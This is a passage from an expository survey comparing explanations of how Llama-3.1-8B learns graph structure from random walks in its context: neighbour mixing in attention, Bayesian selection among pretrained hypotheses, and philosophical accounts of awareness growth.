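Arditi also looked for mixing in Llama itself by plotting each of the last 200 positions of a walk instead of one average per word. Occurrences of the same word cluster by the preceding word. Positions where "math" follows "plane" tend to lie between the centres for "plane" and "math", and positions where it follows "egg" tend to lie between the centres for "egg" and "math". (Neither pair is adjacent on the grid drawn earlier, so Arditi presumably placed the words differently.) Mixing would produce this pattern, and averaging all the positions for each word hides it.

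jackransome found further support in the directions that the layout occupies. Ten runs with the same words in the same places on the grid put the layout in very similar pairs of directions. When the words stayed the same but their places on the grid were shuffled, the pairs of directions barely overlapped, which jackransome had not expected. Neighbour mixing explains it. The axis that runs across the grid is a weighted sum of the words' own vectors, positive for words on one side and negative for words on the other, so moving the words changes the sum. If the model had a general-purpose map with fixed axes, and attached words to places on it, the axes should have stayed where they were.

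### Convergence over context and across layers

The toy model mixes once, but Llama-3.1-8B could mix in each of its 32 layers. Yang and colleagues prove two theorems about repeated mixing in a simplified deep transformer, taking the attention pattern as given.

Their first theorem assumes that each word's representations converge as the text grows, so that the vector for an occurrence of word $x$ at position $k$ is within $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ of a limit $z_x$ that depends only on the word, for some constant $\gamma$. If an attention layer attends only to a certain set of words, in proportion to how often each occurs, then its outputs also converge, and each word's new limit is the average of the previous limits of the words in that set, weighted by frequency.

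The second theorem concerns depth and requires a more specific assumption. Each layer's attention is a mixture of four types, which go to:

- earlier occurrences of the same word (with weight $\rho_A$);
- the word's neighbours on the graph ($\rho_B$);
- all words regardless of the graph ($\rho_O$);
- the first token of the text ($\rho_T$), a common habit of language models that researchers call an attention sink.

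The last two types add the same vector to every word, and PCA removes it. What distinguishes the words after a layer is then

$$z'_x=\rho_A\,z_x+\rho_B\,(\text{weighted average of } z_y \text{ over the neighbours } y \text{ of } x)$$

This is neighbour mixing again, with adjustable weights, and each layer repeats it. On the ring of six, with $\rho_A=\rho_B$, each layer triples the strength of the one-wave patterns relative to the two-wave patterns, so their variance is 9 times that of the two-wave patterns after one layer and 81 times after two. The residual stream slows this growth because it carries an additional copy of each word's own vector past the attention heads. With $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ both at 0.5, the variance ratio grows only about twofold per layer.

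Yang and colleagues prove that the jagged patterns become negligible relative to the smooth ones as first the text and then the number of layers grow without limit. The patterns that remain are the leading eigenvectors of the averaging step, which are the patterns it shrinks least and doesn't otherwise change. For a grid, PCA removes one of these patterns, and the first two of the rest reproduce the grid's layout. They compared this prediction with Llama-3.1-8B's representations between words 2,360 and 2,560 of a walk, and the two layouts match closely after a small rotation. The rotation is allowed because averaging shrinks both patterns equally on a square grid, so PCA can pick any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane.

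*Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) describes such a step as heat spreading along the links of a graph. Each point moves towards the average of its neighbours, and repeating the step over the layers evens out differences between points that strongly attend to each other.

The theory explains the loss of the words' ordinary associations differently from Park and colleagues. Any set of sixteen vectors, one for each word on the grid, can be written as a sum of patterns over the grid that range from smooth to jagged. Since the words' places on the grid have nothing to do with their meanings, the meanings are spread over all of these patterns. The layers suppress the jagged patterns, so the information in them fades. The resulting vectors are still averages of the words' original vectors, but they mostly retain the differences between one side of the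 grid and the other.

This would also explain why the calendar circle of the days of the week survived in the first two components. On the example ring that links Monday to Wednesday and Saturday, one round of neighbour mixing multiplies the variance of the new circle by 2.6 and that of the calendar circle by 0.6, so the new circle gains on the calendar circle by a factor of 4.4. If training had left the calendar circle with more than 4.4 times the variance of the other directions, it would still occupy the first two components after the mixing, and the new circle would appear in later ones.

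The edges of the grid look compressed. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting border words less often, while Yang and colleagues argue that frequency acts through the attention weights. In the grid, "bird" is next to a corner word (apple), a border word (car) and a middle word (milk), which the walk visits in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4. If attention is proportional to frequency, "milk" gets 44% of the weight and "apple" only 22%, so the average pulls "bird" inwards. In effect, the model uses a version of the grid with stronger links near the middle.

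The argument depends on heads that attend to every occurrence of a neighbouring word. An induction head attends only to the words that came right after the current word. A walk moves from "bird" to each of its three neighbours equally often, so an induction head would weight them equally. Previous-token heads would too, because a walk also arrives at "bird" from each neighbour equally often. The two kinds of head in Arditi's account therefore don't produce the extra weight on "milk", although some unevenness near the border appears even without that extra weight.

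**Why the energy falls without vanishing.** Yang and colleagues have two objections to the energy-minimization hypothesis. It doesn't explain why a model would follow such a principle, and the energy never reaches zero even though a zero-energy solution (the same vector for every word) is easy to find. In their theory, both the layout and the falling energy are consequences of repeated averaging. The ring of six illustrates this. The table gives the energy divided by the total variance, counting each link once:

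| Rounds of mixing | Energy of all patterns | Part from the two one-wave patterns | Part from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The total halves in the first round because mixing removes the jagged patterns, which have the highest energy. The part from the smooth patterns grows because they make up a growing share of what is left, and the total settles at 1. Yang and colleagues found the same behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, where the overall energy falls from layer to layer while the energy in the smoothest directions rises. Suppressing jagged patterns should also make a model tolerate occasional wrong steps in the walk, which they tested by making 1% of the steps random jumps.

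The table shows that the energy can fall in a process that has no energy term, so the falling energy that Park and colleagues measured is weak evidence for a process that searches for the right structure. The two descriptions overlap, though, because moving each word's representation towards the average of its neighbours moves it in the direction that reduces the Dirichlet energy fastest on a ring. A layer that does this could fairly be described as performing one step of energy minimization. Yang and colleagues are still right that the model doesn't need to represent the graph or compute an energy to take that step. It only needs to attend to neighbouring words, which appear next to each other in the text.

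### What the account leaves unexplained

Arditi lists several ways in which the toy model is too simple. For example, a real attention head multiplies the previous word's vector by matrices fixed in training before adding it, and these matrices keep at most 128 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B. This transformation can change the shape of the map. If a head moved everything it copied into directions at right angles to the words' own vectors, without shrinking it, the alternating pattern on the ring of six would have a variance of 2, compared with 1.25 for each of the one-wave and two-wave patterns. The first principal component would then split the words into two groups instead of arranging them in a ring.

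So neighbour mixing produces the map only if a copied word is written at least partly in the directions that its own vector already occupies. The plot of individual positions suggests that this happens in Llama, because an occurrence of "math" shifts towards the centre for the preceding word. Yang and colleagues' theory doesn't settle whether it happens, because its formulas apply the same transformation to a word's own vector and to those of its neighbours.

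Arditi also points out that previous-token heads work from the start of the text, while the grid becomes clear only after many words. The number of occurrences in each average can't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues average over the last 50 words whether the text is 400 or 1,400 words long. If previous-token heads alone produced the grid, it should look about equally clear at both lengths.

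Yang and colleagues' theory explains why the layout should sharpen with more text. As the text grows, a head that spreads its attention over all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours has more of them to average, and chance imbalances in the walk even out. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the length, so it halves between word 350 and word 1,400. The theory doesn't explain a sudden change because it contains no threshold, so any sudden rise in accuracy would have to come from how the model turns its internal scores into probabilities.

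The theory is also hard to combine with Arditi's account. A previous-token head gives nearly all its attention to a single position, whereas the first theorem requires attention to all the neighbours in proportion to their frequency. Induction heads come closer to meeting this requirement, but removing the 32 strongest did not destroy the grid. Weaker induction heads may have been enough to maintain it, and Arditi judged the result from plots rather than by measuring the energy. Neither work identifies the heads that average over the whole text. In the theory, all occurrences of a word also converge to the same vector, but in Arditi's plot they still form separate clusters by the preceding word after 1,200 words or more.

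Finally, Yang and colleagues assume their attention patterns rather than deriving them from how models train. To check the assumption, they measured how much of Llama's attention goes to the same word, neighbouring words or the first token, and found that the total was more than 72%. That total includes attention to the first token, which adds the same vector to every word and so doesn't affect the layout. The total also doesn't show whether the heads divide their attention among the neighbours by frequency, as the proofs require.

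### Two graphs in one text

Kowalyshyn and colleagues raise a different objection. When they mixed walks on a grid and a ring of the same sixteen words, Llama-3.1-8B formed two separate layouts. They argue that a circuit that accumulates local transitions would have produced one blended representation, and conclude that the model infers structure and copies at the same time.

Neighbour mixing can keep two layouts separate, however. In a text that is half a walk through the days in calendar order and half a walk on the ring that links Monday to Wednesday and Saturday, each day's class mean is its own vector plus the average of four neighbours, two from each ring. If the vectors start out random, the calendar circle has a variance of 1.44, the new circle 0.74 and the one remaining circle 0.19. PCA would show the calendar in the first two components and the new ring in the next two, even though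 the mixing used only one average. The example is favourable because the two circles are exactly at right angles. A grid and a ring that place the same sixteen words at random would overlap somewhat and separate less cleanly.

The two layouts are therefore compatible with the copying account. Kowalyshyn and colleagues' case for structure inference depends more on their other experiments, in which they altered the model's representations and measured how its predictions changed.

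## The view that the model selects among structures it already represents

Graph tracing may be like recognizing a tune after a few bars, where the listener identifies a tune they already know rather than learning a new one. Training on a wide range of text could leave a model able to represent many structures, perhaps including grids and rings, and the prompt would then only shift its predictions towards the structure that fits. On this view, the layouts in the plots show the model selecting a structure it could already represent.

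The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis it can consider. It then multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one. Hypotheses that predicted the data well gain probability and the rest lose it, but a hypothesis outside the original set can't gain any.

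### Pretraining as a source of hypotheses

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Biographies in the training text tend to give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer early on what kind of document it is reading, and the same ability lets it infer the pattern in the prompt.

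In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which sets the rules that generate its words. A model that has learned the training distribution exactly then predicts

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{next}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

This is an average of all the concepts' predictions, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt. The model doesn't need to compute the weights explicitly, since they are implicit in any sufficiently good prediction. The weights of wrong concepts shrink exponentially with the number of examples. If a rival concept gives each example half the probability that the right one does, twenty examples reduce its relative weight by a factor of about a million.

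Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the right concept becomes the most probable even though prompts look unlike training documents. For instance, no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof requires each example to carry enough information about the concept to outweigh this mismatch. It also assumes that the right concept belongs to the family that generated the training text, which is disputed for graph tracing. If training left the model with no hypothesis that fits a walk on a grid of arbitrary words, the theorem doesn't apply.

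Their experiments don't test the assumption, because they trained small models on artificial documents generated from hidden concepts. Experiments that vary the training data could test whether ordinary training text provides hypotheses about graphs.

### How steady evidence produces a sudden jump

The Bayesian account has a natural explanation for the sudden rise in accuracy. The log-odds of two hypotheses is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and Bayes' rule updates it by adding a term for the evidence.

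Suppose a model has two hypotheses about its prompt. If the words follow a graph, it can predict them with an accuracy of 0.90, and if they are ordinary text, it gives the valid words a total probability of only 0.05. The log-odds for the graph start at −10, which is odds of about 1 in 22,000, and each word adds 0.02 to the log-odds.

| Words read | Log-odds of the graph | Probability of the graph | Accuracy |
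|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 300 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 400 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 600 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 700 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.90 |

Every word adds the same amount of evidence, but three quarters of the rise in accuracy happens between words 400 and 600.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a model of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 earlier questions with answers that all matched a certain persona, such as a psychopathic one. They assumed that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples $N$, so that

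$$\text{log-odds}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the prior, $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ a discount. The log-odds crosses zero at

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, halving the model's initial resistance to the persona would therefore cut the number of examples needed to a quarter. They changed the resistance by steering the model (adding a vector to its representations) and treated the steering as a shift in $b$. The fitted formula predicted the probabilities in held-out conditions with a correlation of 0.98 and the turning points with a correlation of 0.97.

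The fit is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model has hypotheses. With two possible answers, the log-odds is the difference between their output scores, so copying answers from earlier in the prompt could also produce an S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues also estimate the prior from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that they consider only two-way choices and that their formula fits averages over many prompts better than the raw data.

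Graph tracing offers many more than two possibilities. A rough calculation, not from their paper, suggests that a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses already included grids should learn much faster than Llama does. There are about 2.6 trillion ways to place sixteen given words on a four-by-four grid, counting rotations and reflections as the same, so identifying one takes about 41 bits of evidence. On the right grid, each step of the walk has a probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, compared with 1/16 if the words come in random order, so each step gives about 2.4 bits of evidence on average. A learner that started out undecided between a random order and some grid would favour the grid after about 18 steps, or about 30 if it initially considered grids a billion times less likely. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 1,000 steps to do the task well.

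The discount $\alpha$ can make up the difference, but it needs a justification. Kowalyshyn and colleagues, who apply the same formula to graphs, attribute it to correlation between the steps of a walk. But once the current word is known, the next step of a random walk doesn't depend on earlier ones, so the evidence for the right graph over a random order should grow in proportion to the length of the text. The evidence would grow more slowly if the rival hypothesis also improved with more text, as it would if it were a rule that counts word pairs, but then the model would already be predicting well without the graph.

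### The argument from fixed weights

The most general argument for the view needs no experiments. A model's weights determine the probability of every possible next token after every possible text. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any whole sequence:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Because the weights stay fixed while the model reads, this joint distribution over sequences is complete before the prompt arrives. The model makes its prediction by conditioning this distribution on the prompt, as a Bayesian learner conditions on data. So the walk can only bring out expectations about such walks that the weights already contained.

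Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, start from the same joint distribution and argue that in-context learning follows from training a model to predict the next token well, whatever its architecture, because good prediction requires narrowing down which process is producing the text. They claim this only for text from the training distribution. A 1,400-word walk over apple, milk and sand is probably not typical of that distribution, so a model can predict its training text very well and still behave in almost any way on the walk.

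Moving from a joint distribution to a set of hypotheses also takes an extra assumption. In the classic case, the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability, as with coin tosses. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that predictions for such data always have the form of Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias. Order matters in a walk, so the analogous condition is that a sequence's probability depends only on its first word and on how often each step occurs. If this condition holds and the walk keeps returning to its starting point, the distribution is a mixture of Markov chains, which are tables of the probability of each next word given the current one. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, use this form for small transformers trained on data generated from such a mixture. They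 point out that it holds exactly only for an idealized model that has learned those data perfectly. Nothing guarantees that Llama's predictions meet the condition.

Even if they did, the hypotheses would be tables of steps and need not include any grids. Suppose a learner's prior treats each row of the table separately and gives every possible row equal probability. To make an exact Bayesian prediction, the learner counts how often each word has followed the current one, adds one to every count and divides by the new total. With sixteen words in use, if "milk" has been followed three times by "sand" and once by "bird", then "sand" gets a probability of 4/20, "bird" 2/20 and every other word 1/20.

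A Bayesian learner that estimates each row of the transition matrix separately does nearly what a statistical induction head does, so a copying circuit can approximate Bayesian inference. A learner whose hypotheses are undirected graphs has a different prior, and would expect "milk" to follow "sand" after seeing "milk sand" once. The row-by-row learner would not, because "milk sand" gives it no information about which words follow "sand". Evidence that a model conditions on its prompt therefore doesn't show that it selects a grid.

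Another problem is that the argument applies to every deterministic learner. Consider a program that starts with no graphs in memory, reads a sequence, generates candidate graphs one at a time according to some rule, and keeps the first one that fits. Its code fixes its prediction after every possible sequence, so it too has a complete joint distribution from the start. Yet when the sequence comes from a grid, the program has no representation of that grid until it constructs one while reading.

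A defender of selection could correctly reply that the code already determined that the program would arrive at the grid. But in that sense, "already represents" means only "would come to represent, given the right text". Defenders of the meaning and copying readings could accept this too, so it doesn't favour selection.

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, makes a related point about people with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight may change their mind about whether it is green, blue or violet. The rules of probability govern how these opinions should change together, but they don't explain how the person first acquired the idea of violet. The view that the model undergoes awareness growth starts from the same missing explanation.

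### Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

The selection view is testable because a learner that holds a fixed set of hypotheses, and only shifts probability among them, must make predictions that are consistent with one another. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models meet one such requirement, the martingale property. For exchangeable data, a learner's prediction should not change on average when it also conditions on data it generated itself, because those data contain no new information.

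For example, a learner that starts by considering every bias of a coin equally likely will, after seeing three heads in four flips, give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. If it samples that flip from its own prediction and updates on the result, its prediction rises to 5/7 after heads, which it samples two times in three, and falls to 4/7 after tails, so the average prediction is still 2/3.

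Falck and colleagues gave this kind of test to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After 50 observed coin flips, most of the models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed in some conditions. The models failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

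Later tests support a more qualified answer. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question, with each answer added to the prompt. The average probabilities of the answers drifted for about five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

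Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much the failures worsen predictions. Changing the order of a set of examples often changes a model's prediction, which rules out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. But after 256 random binary symbols, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were only 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian ones, and those of Qwen2.5-14B 0.011 bits worse. They blended each model's predictions with 1% of a uniform guess before scoring them. These losses are small compared with the one bit it takes to predict a fair coin flip.

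Researchers disagree about where the remaining errors come from. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute most of them to poor priors and find the updates roughly right. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters coin flips one at a time in a conversation, and found that the models updated in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The smaller models stayed too close to even odds, while the larger ones often moved too far towards certainty. The way the flips were presented explains some of this, especially in small models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models make updates closer to the correct ones, so the failures of small models may not carry over to the strongest systems of late 2026.

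None of these tests used walks on graphs, and passing them wouldn't show whether a model selects a structure or copies. A learner that predicts heads at the frequency seen so far also has the martingale property. After three heads in four flips, it predicts heads with probability 0.75. If it samples the next flip from that prediction, its new prediction will be 0.8 with probability 0.75 and 0.6 with probability 0.25, which averages 0.75. Chlon and colleagues compared their models with this kind of counting and found that the models were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the counts when there were few examples, but the difference vanished as the number grew. Graph tracing uses hundreds of words, but examples of what follows each word accumulate separately, so there are fewer for each.

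### A grid and a ring in the same text

Kowalyshyn and colleagues applied the belief model to graph tracing in Llama-3.1-8B. They built each prompt from 100-token segments. Each segment was a walk on a ring of sixteen words with probability $\rho$, and a walk on a four-by-four grid otherwise. In one version the two graphs shared the same words, and in another they used different words.

They fitted an S-shaped accuracy curve for each graph, using only that graph's share of the text as its evidence. The prior for each graph depends on the graph's complexity:

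$$b_k=b_0-\lambda\,C(H_k)$$

Here $b_0$ is a common starting point, $\lambda$ is the penalty for complexity, and $C(H_k)$ is the number of links times the four bits needed to name one of sixteen words. The grid has 24 links and the ring 16, so their complexities are 96 and 64 bits. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that a positive $\lambda$ would be a sign that the model infers structure, because induction heads treat all transitions alike and would give a $\lambda$ near zero.

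In both versions, the fitted $\lambda$ was positive, and the model learned the ring with less text than the grid. As the ring's share of the text grew, the turning point for the grid came later. A separate evidence rate for each graph gave a better fit than a shared rate, even after a penalty for the three extra parameters. With shared words, the fitted $b_0$ was −15, the lowest value the researchers had allowed, and they warn that this may have distorted the estimated gap between the graphs.

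These fits are weak evidence for a preference for simplicity. With only two graphs, $b_0$ and $\lambda$ can reproduce any pair of priors, and $\lambda$ is the difference between the two priors divided by 32. A positive $\lambda$ therefore means only that the grid had the lower prior, and anything else that makes the grid harder would also make $\lambda$ positive.

A model that only copied steps it had already seen would also need more text to learn the grid than the ring. In the long run, a walk takes every possible step equally often. Counting both directions, the grid has 48 possible steps and the ring has 32, so after 480 words each step has occurred about 10 times on the grid and 15 times on the ring. If the model had to see each step a certain number of times, it would need 1.5 times as much text for the grid. The paper's complexity measure has the same ratio, 96 bits for the grid and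 64 for the ring, because it is proportional to the number of possible steps.

The number of neighbours also affects the total probability of the valid next words. Suppose that the copying heads add 12 points to the output scores, split equally among the valid next words, and that the rest of the vocabulary together counts as much as one word with a score of 6. On the ring, two words get 6 points each, and their total probability is 0.67. In the middle of the grid, four words get 3 points each, and their total probability is 0.17. The model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so the same 12 points produce a higher total probability when fewer words share them.

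Walks also cover the ring more slowly than the grid. A walk on the ring takes 120 steps on average to visit all sixteen words. It takes an average of 64 steps to reach the word farthest from its start, while a walk on the grid takes only about 45 to get from one corner to the opposite one. A copier can predict the next word only if the current word has appeared before. Early walks revisit words more often on the ring, so the copier would do better there at first. This advantage should be small after a few hundred words, because by then both walks have usually visited every word.

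The later turning point in mixed text can also be explained without competition between hypotheses. If half the text comes from the ring, a copier gets half as many grid steps, so it needs about twice as much text to reach the turning point. The belief model also assumes this, since it counts only each graph's own share of the text.

The complexity measure also fits the selection view poorly. It lists a graph's links one by one, as a learner with no notion of a grid would have to. A learner that already represented grids and rings would only need to specify where the words go, which takes about 41 bits for the grid and 39 for the ring. A better test would rearrange the grid's links at random while keeping each word's number of neighbours. The new graph would still have a complexity of 96 bits but no familiar shape. A model that selects among known shapes should learn it more slowly than the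 grid, whereas one that simply copies should learn both at about the same speed.

**Both layouts could come from averaging.** Kowalyshyn and colleagues found separate grid and ring layouts in mixed text. This is compatible with copying, because neighbour mixing can keep two layouts apart, as the example with two orders of the days of the week showed. If a grid and a ring place the same words independently, one round of mixing would typically give the smoothest ring patterns about twice the variance of an average pattern, and the smoothest grid patterns nearly as much. The leading components should therefore contain both layouts, but a simulation would be needed to tell whether they would separate as cleanly as in the published plots.

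Each word's class mean averages its occurrences in grid-walk segments with those in ring-walk segments. These averages would contain both layouts even if the model switched completely from one to the other at every change of segment, so the plots don't show that the model holds both structures at any one moment. Averaging the occurrences from each kind of segment separately would help to show whether it does.

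Kowalyshyn and colleagues also measured a normalized Dirichlet energy, which rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens. They had expected it to fall as the model picked up the graph, as it did in experiments by Park and colleagues and by Lepori and colleagues. They nevertheless conclude that the internal geometry and the change in behaviour "move together".

The rise is smaller than the reported uncertainty in the later value (0.076), so it may be just noise. Words at equal distances from one another would score about 1.07 on either graph, so neighbours were somewhat closer than chance at both lengths. The ring can still become clearer in a plot while the energy stays the same, because the plot shows two directions and the energy covers all 4,096. But the measurement does not support the claim that the representations moved towards the graph as the text grew longer.

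## The view that the change resembles growth in awareness

Bayes' rule doesn't cover a learner who starts to consider a new possibility, as when someone first acquires the idea of violet. Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth, and they disagree about how a reasonable person should revise their beliefs in response.

Graph tracing could be a case of growth in awareness, because the grid shows up in Llama-3.1-8B's representations only after the model has read a lot of the walk. However, theories of awareness growth are about people and idealized agents, so applying them to a neural network requires deciding what counts as a possibility for the network.

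### New evidence and new possibilities

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew uses the example of someone guessing the politics of their friend Jan. Their credence, or degree of belief, is 3/12 that Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that Jan is a centrist and 7/12 that Jan is a conservative. If they learn that Jan isn't a conservative, Bayes' rule removes that possibility and rescales the other two credences to 3/5 and 2/5.

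Suppose they learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept of a leftist. They now have a fourth possibility, and they can't use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is, because their three credences already add up to 1 and no evidence can raise a credence that starts at zero.

Adding "leftist" is an expansion, because the new possibility excludes all the old ones. In a refinement, an old possibility splits. Someone who sorts people only into left and right might notice that they also differ in how authoritarian they are. "Jan is on the left" would then split into "Jan is a left-authoritarian" and "Jan is a left-libertarian".

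In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) construct the possible states from the acts open to a person and the consequences those acts could have. A state specifies which consequence every act would lead to, so two acts that could each have either of two consequences give 2 × 2 = 4 states.

| Discovery | Acts | Consequences | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A new consequence | 2 | 3 | 9: the old four and five new ones |
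| A new act | 3 | 2 | 8: each old state splits in two |
| A new link between a known act and a known consequence | 2 | 2 | 4: some that had zero probability become possible |

In Karni and Vierø's account, a new consequence expands the set of states a person can conceive of, and a new act refines it. Their example of a new link comes from Panama, where French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that one led to the other. Karni and Vierø don't count such a discovery as genuine growth in awareness, because the person could already conceive of every state and had only ruled some out.

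### The reverse-Bayesian rule

Karni and Vierø propose that awareness growth should leave the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. If $P$ gives a person's credences before the growth and $P^+$ gives them afterwards, then for any two old possibilities $A$ and $B$

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of someone wondering what film a cinema is showing. Suppose the person gives a thriller a probability of 0.6 and a comedy 0.4, then realizes that it could be a drama. If they give drama 0.2, reverse Bayesianism divides the remaining 0.8 between thriller and comedy in the old ratio of 3 to 2, giving 0.48 and 0.32. The rule gets its name because, if the person later learned that the film isn't a drama, Bayes' rule would return the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

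Under a refinement, the old credences don't change. If the person realizes that the film's language could be easy or difficult, the 0.6 for a thriller might divide into 0.45 and 0.15, which still add up to 0.6.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choices. One assumption is that discovering a new consequence doesn't change which of two gambles a person prefers, as long as the gambles differ only in the old states. Someone who would rather bet on a thriller than on a comedy shouldn't switch after learning that dramas exist. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism likewise doesn't specify where a person's first credences should come from.

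### The singer and the coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues against the rule with two cases. In the first, a guest staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower. The guest assigns probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. The guest then realizes that there might be another tenant.

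"Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal credences, so the rule requires them to stay equal, which leaves zero credence that the other tenant is singing. Limiting the rule to mutually exclusive possibilities doesn't help, because the credence that the landlord is singing must then stay equal to both of those credences, and the other tenant again gets zero.

The second case is a fair coin that someone believes always has a lion on the tails side. They then find out that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. The credences before the discovery match those in the first case, but the sensible response is different. If the new possibility takes 0.2 in each case, the credences should be roughly:

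| Case | Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | Another tenant | – | 0.2 |
| | Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |
| | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The landlord should stay as probable as Bob, the narrower possibility, but heads should stay as probable as tails, the broader one. No rule based only on the earlier credences can give both answers, because those credences are the same in both cases.

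Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes even to possibilities that have never crossed their minds. A guest on a first visit to what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but a close friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so something else about their states of mind must explain the difference. Mahtani sets aside cases involving radically new concepts and childhood learning, where it is less clear that the person had any earlier attitude.

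*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) defends a modified version of the rule that divides awareness growth into two stages. A person first works out which of their old possibilities correspond to which new ones, then adjusts their credences. In the singer case, the old idea of "a tenant" could correspond to the new idea of "Bob", which keeps Bob and the landlord equally likely. In the coin case, the old idea of "a lion" could correspond to "tails", which keeps heads and tails equally likely. The matching strongly affects the result. Roussos leaves open how people do it, but proposes that they should disturb their earlier reasoning as little as possible.

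Other critics doubt that any general rule exists. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. This person suspects an affair until another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party. The new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should change. Pettigrew applies six arguments for using Bayes' rule on new evidence to awareness growth and finds that they support three different rules, one of which allows any response.

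### Why the rule is a poor test for a language model

We can't tell whether a model's awareness has grown by checking whether its old probabilities keep their ratios when a new possibility appears, as the rule requires. The critics' cases show that the ratios can change when awareness grows, and a language model can keep them the same for a much simpler reason.

When a model turns its scores into probabilities, raising one word's score while the others stay fixed shrinks all the other probabilities by the same proportion. For example, two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 fall to 0.48 and 0.32 when a third word rises to 0.2, whatever caused the rise.

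A Bayesian learner could also arrive at these numbers without any growth in awareness. Suppose it had always given the third possibility a probability of one in a billion. If it then saw evidence 250 million times as likely under that possibility as under either of the others, it would end up with 0.48, 0.32 and 0.2. The final probabilities are therefore not enough to tell whether the third possibility was new to the learner or had only seemed very unlikely.

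The rule also assumes that the possibilities stay the same through the change. If graph tracing gives "milk" a new meaning, as Park and colleagues propose, predictions about "milk" at the start and end of the text may not be about the same thing.

### Whether growth ever adds anything

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that every case of awareness growth is a refinement. The example is someone with a wrapped book who thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems, and who has never heard of short stories. They should also have some credence in "something else". When they learn what short stories are, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", while the credences for novels and poems can stay where they were. Awareness growth is then an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart.

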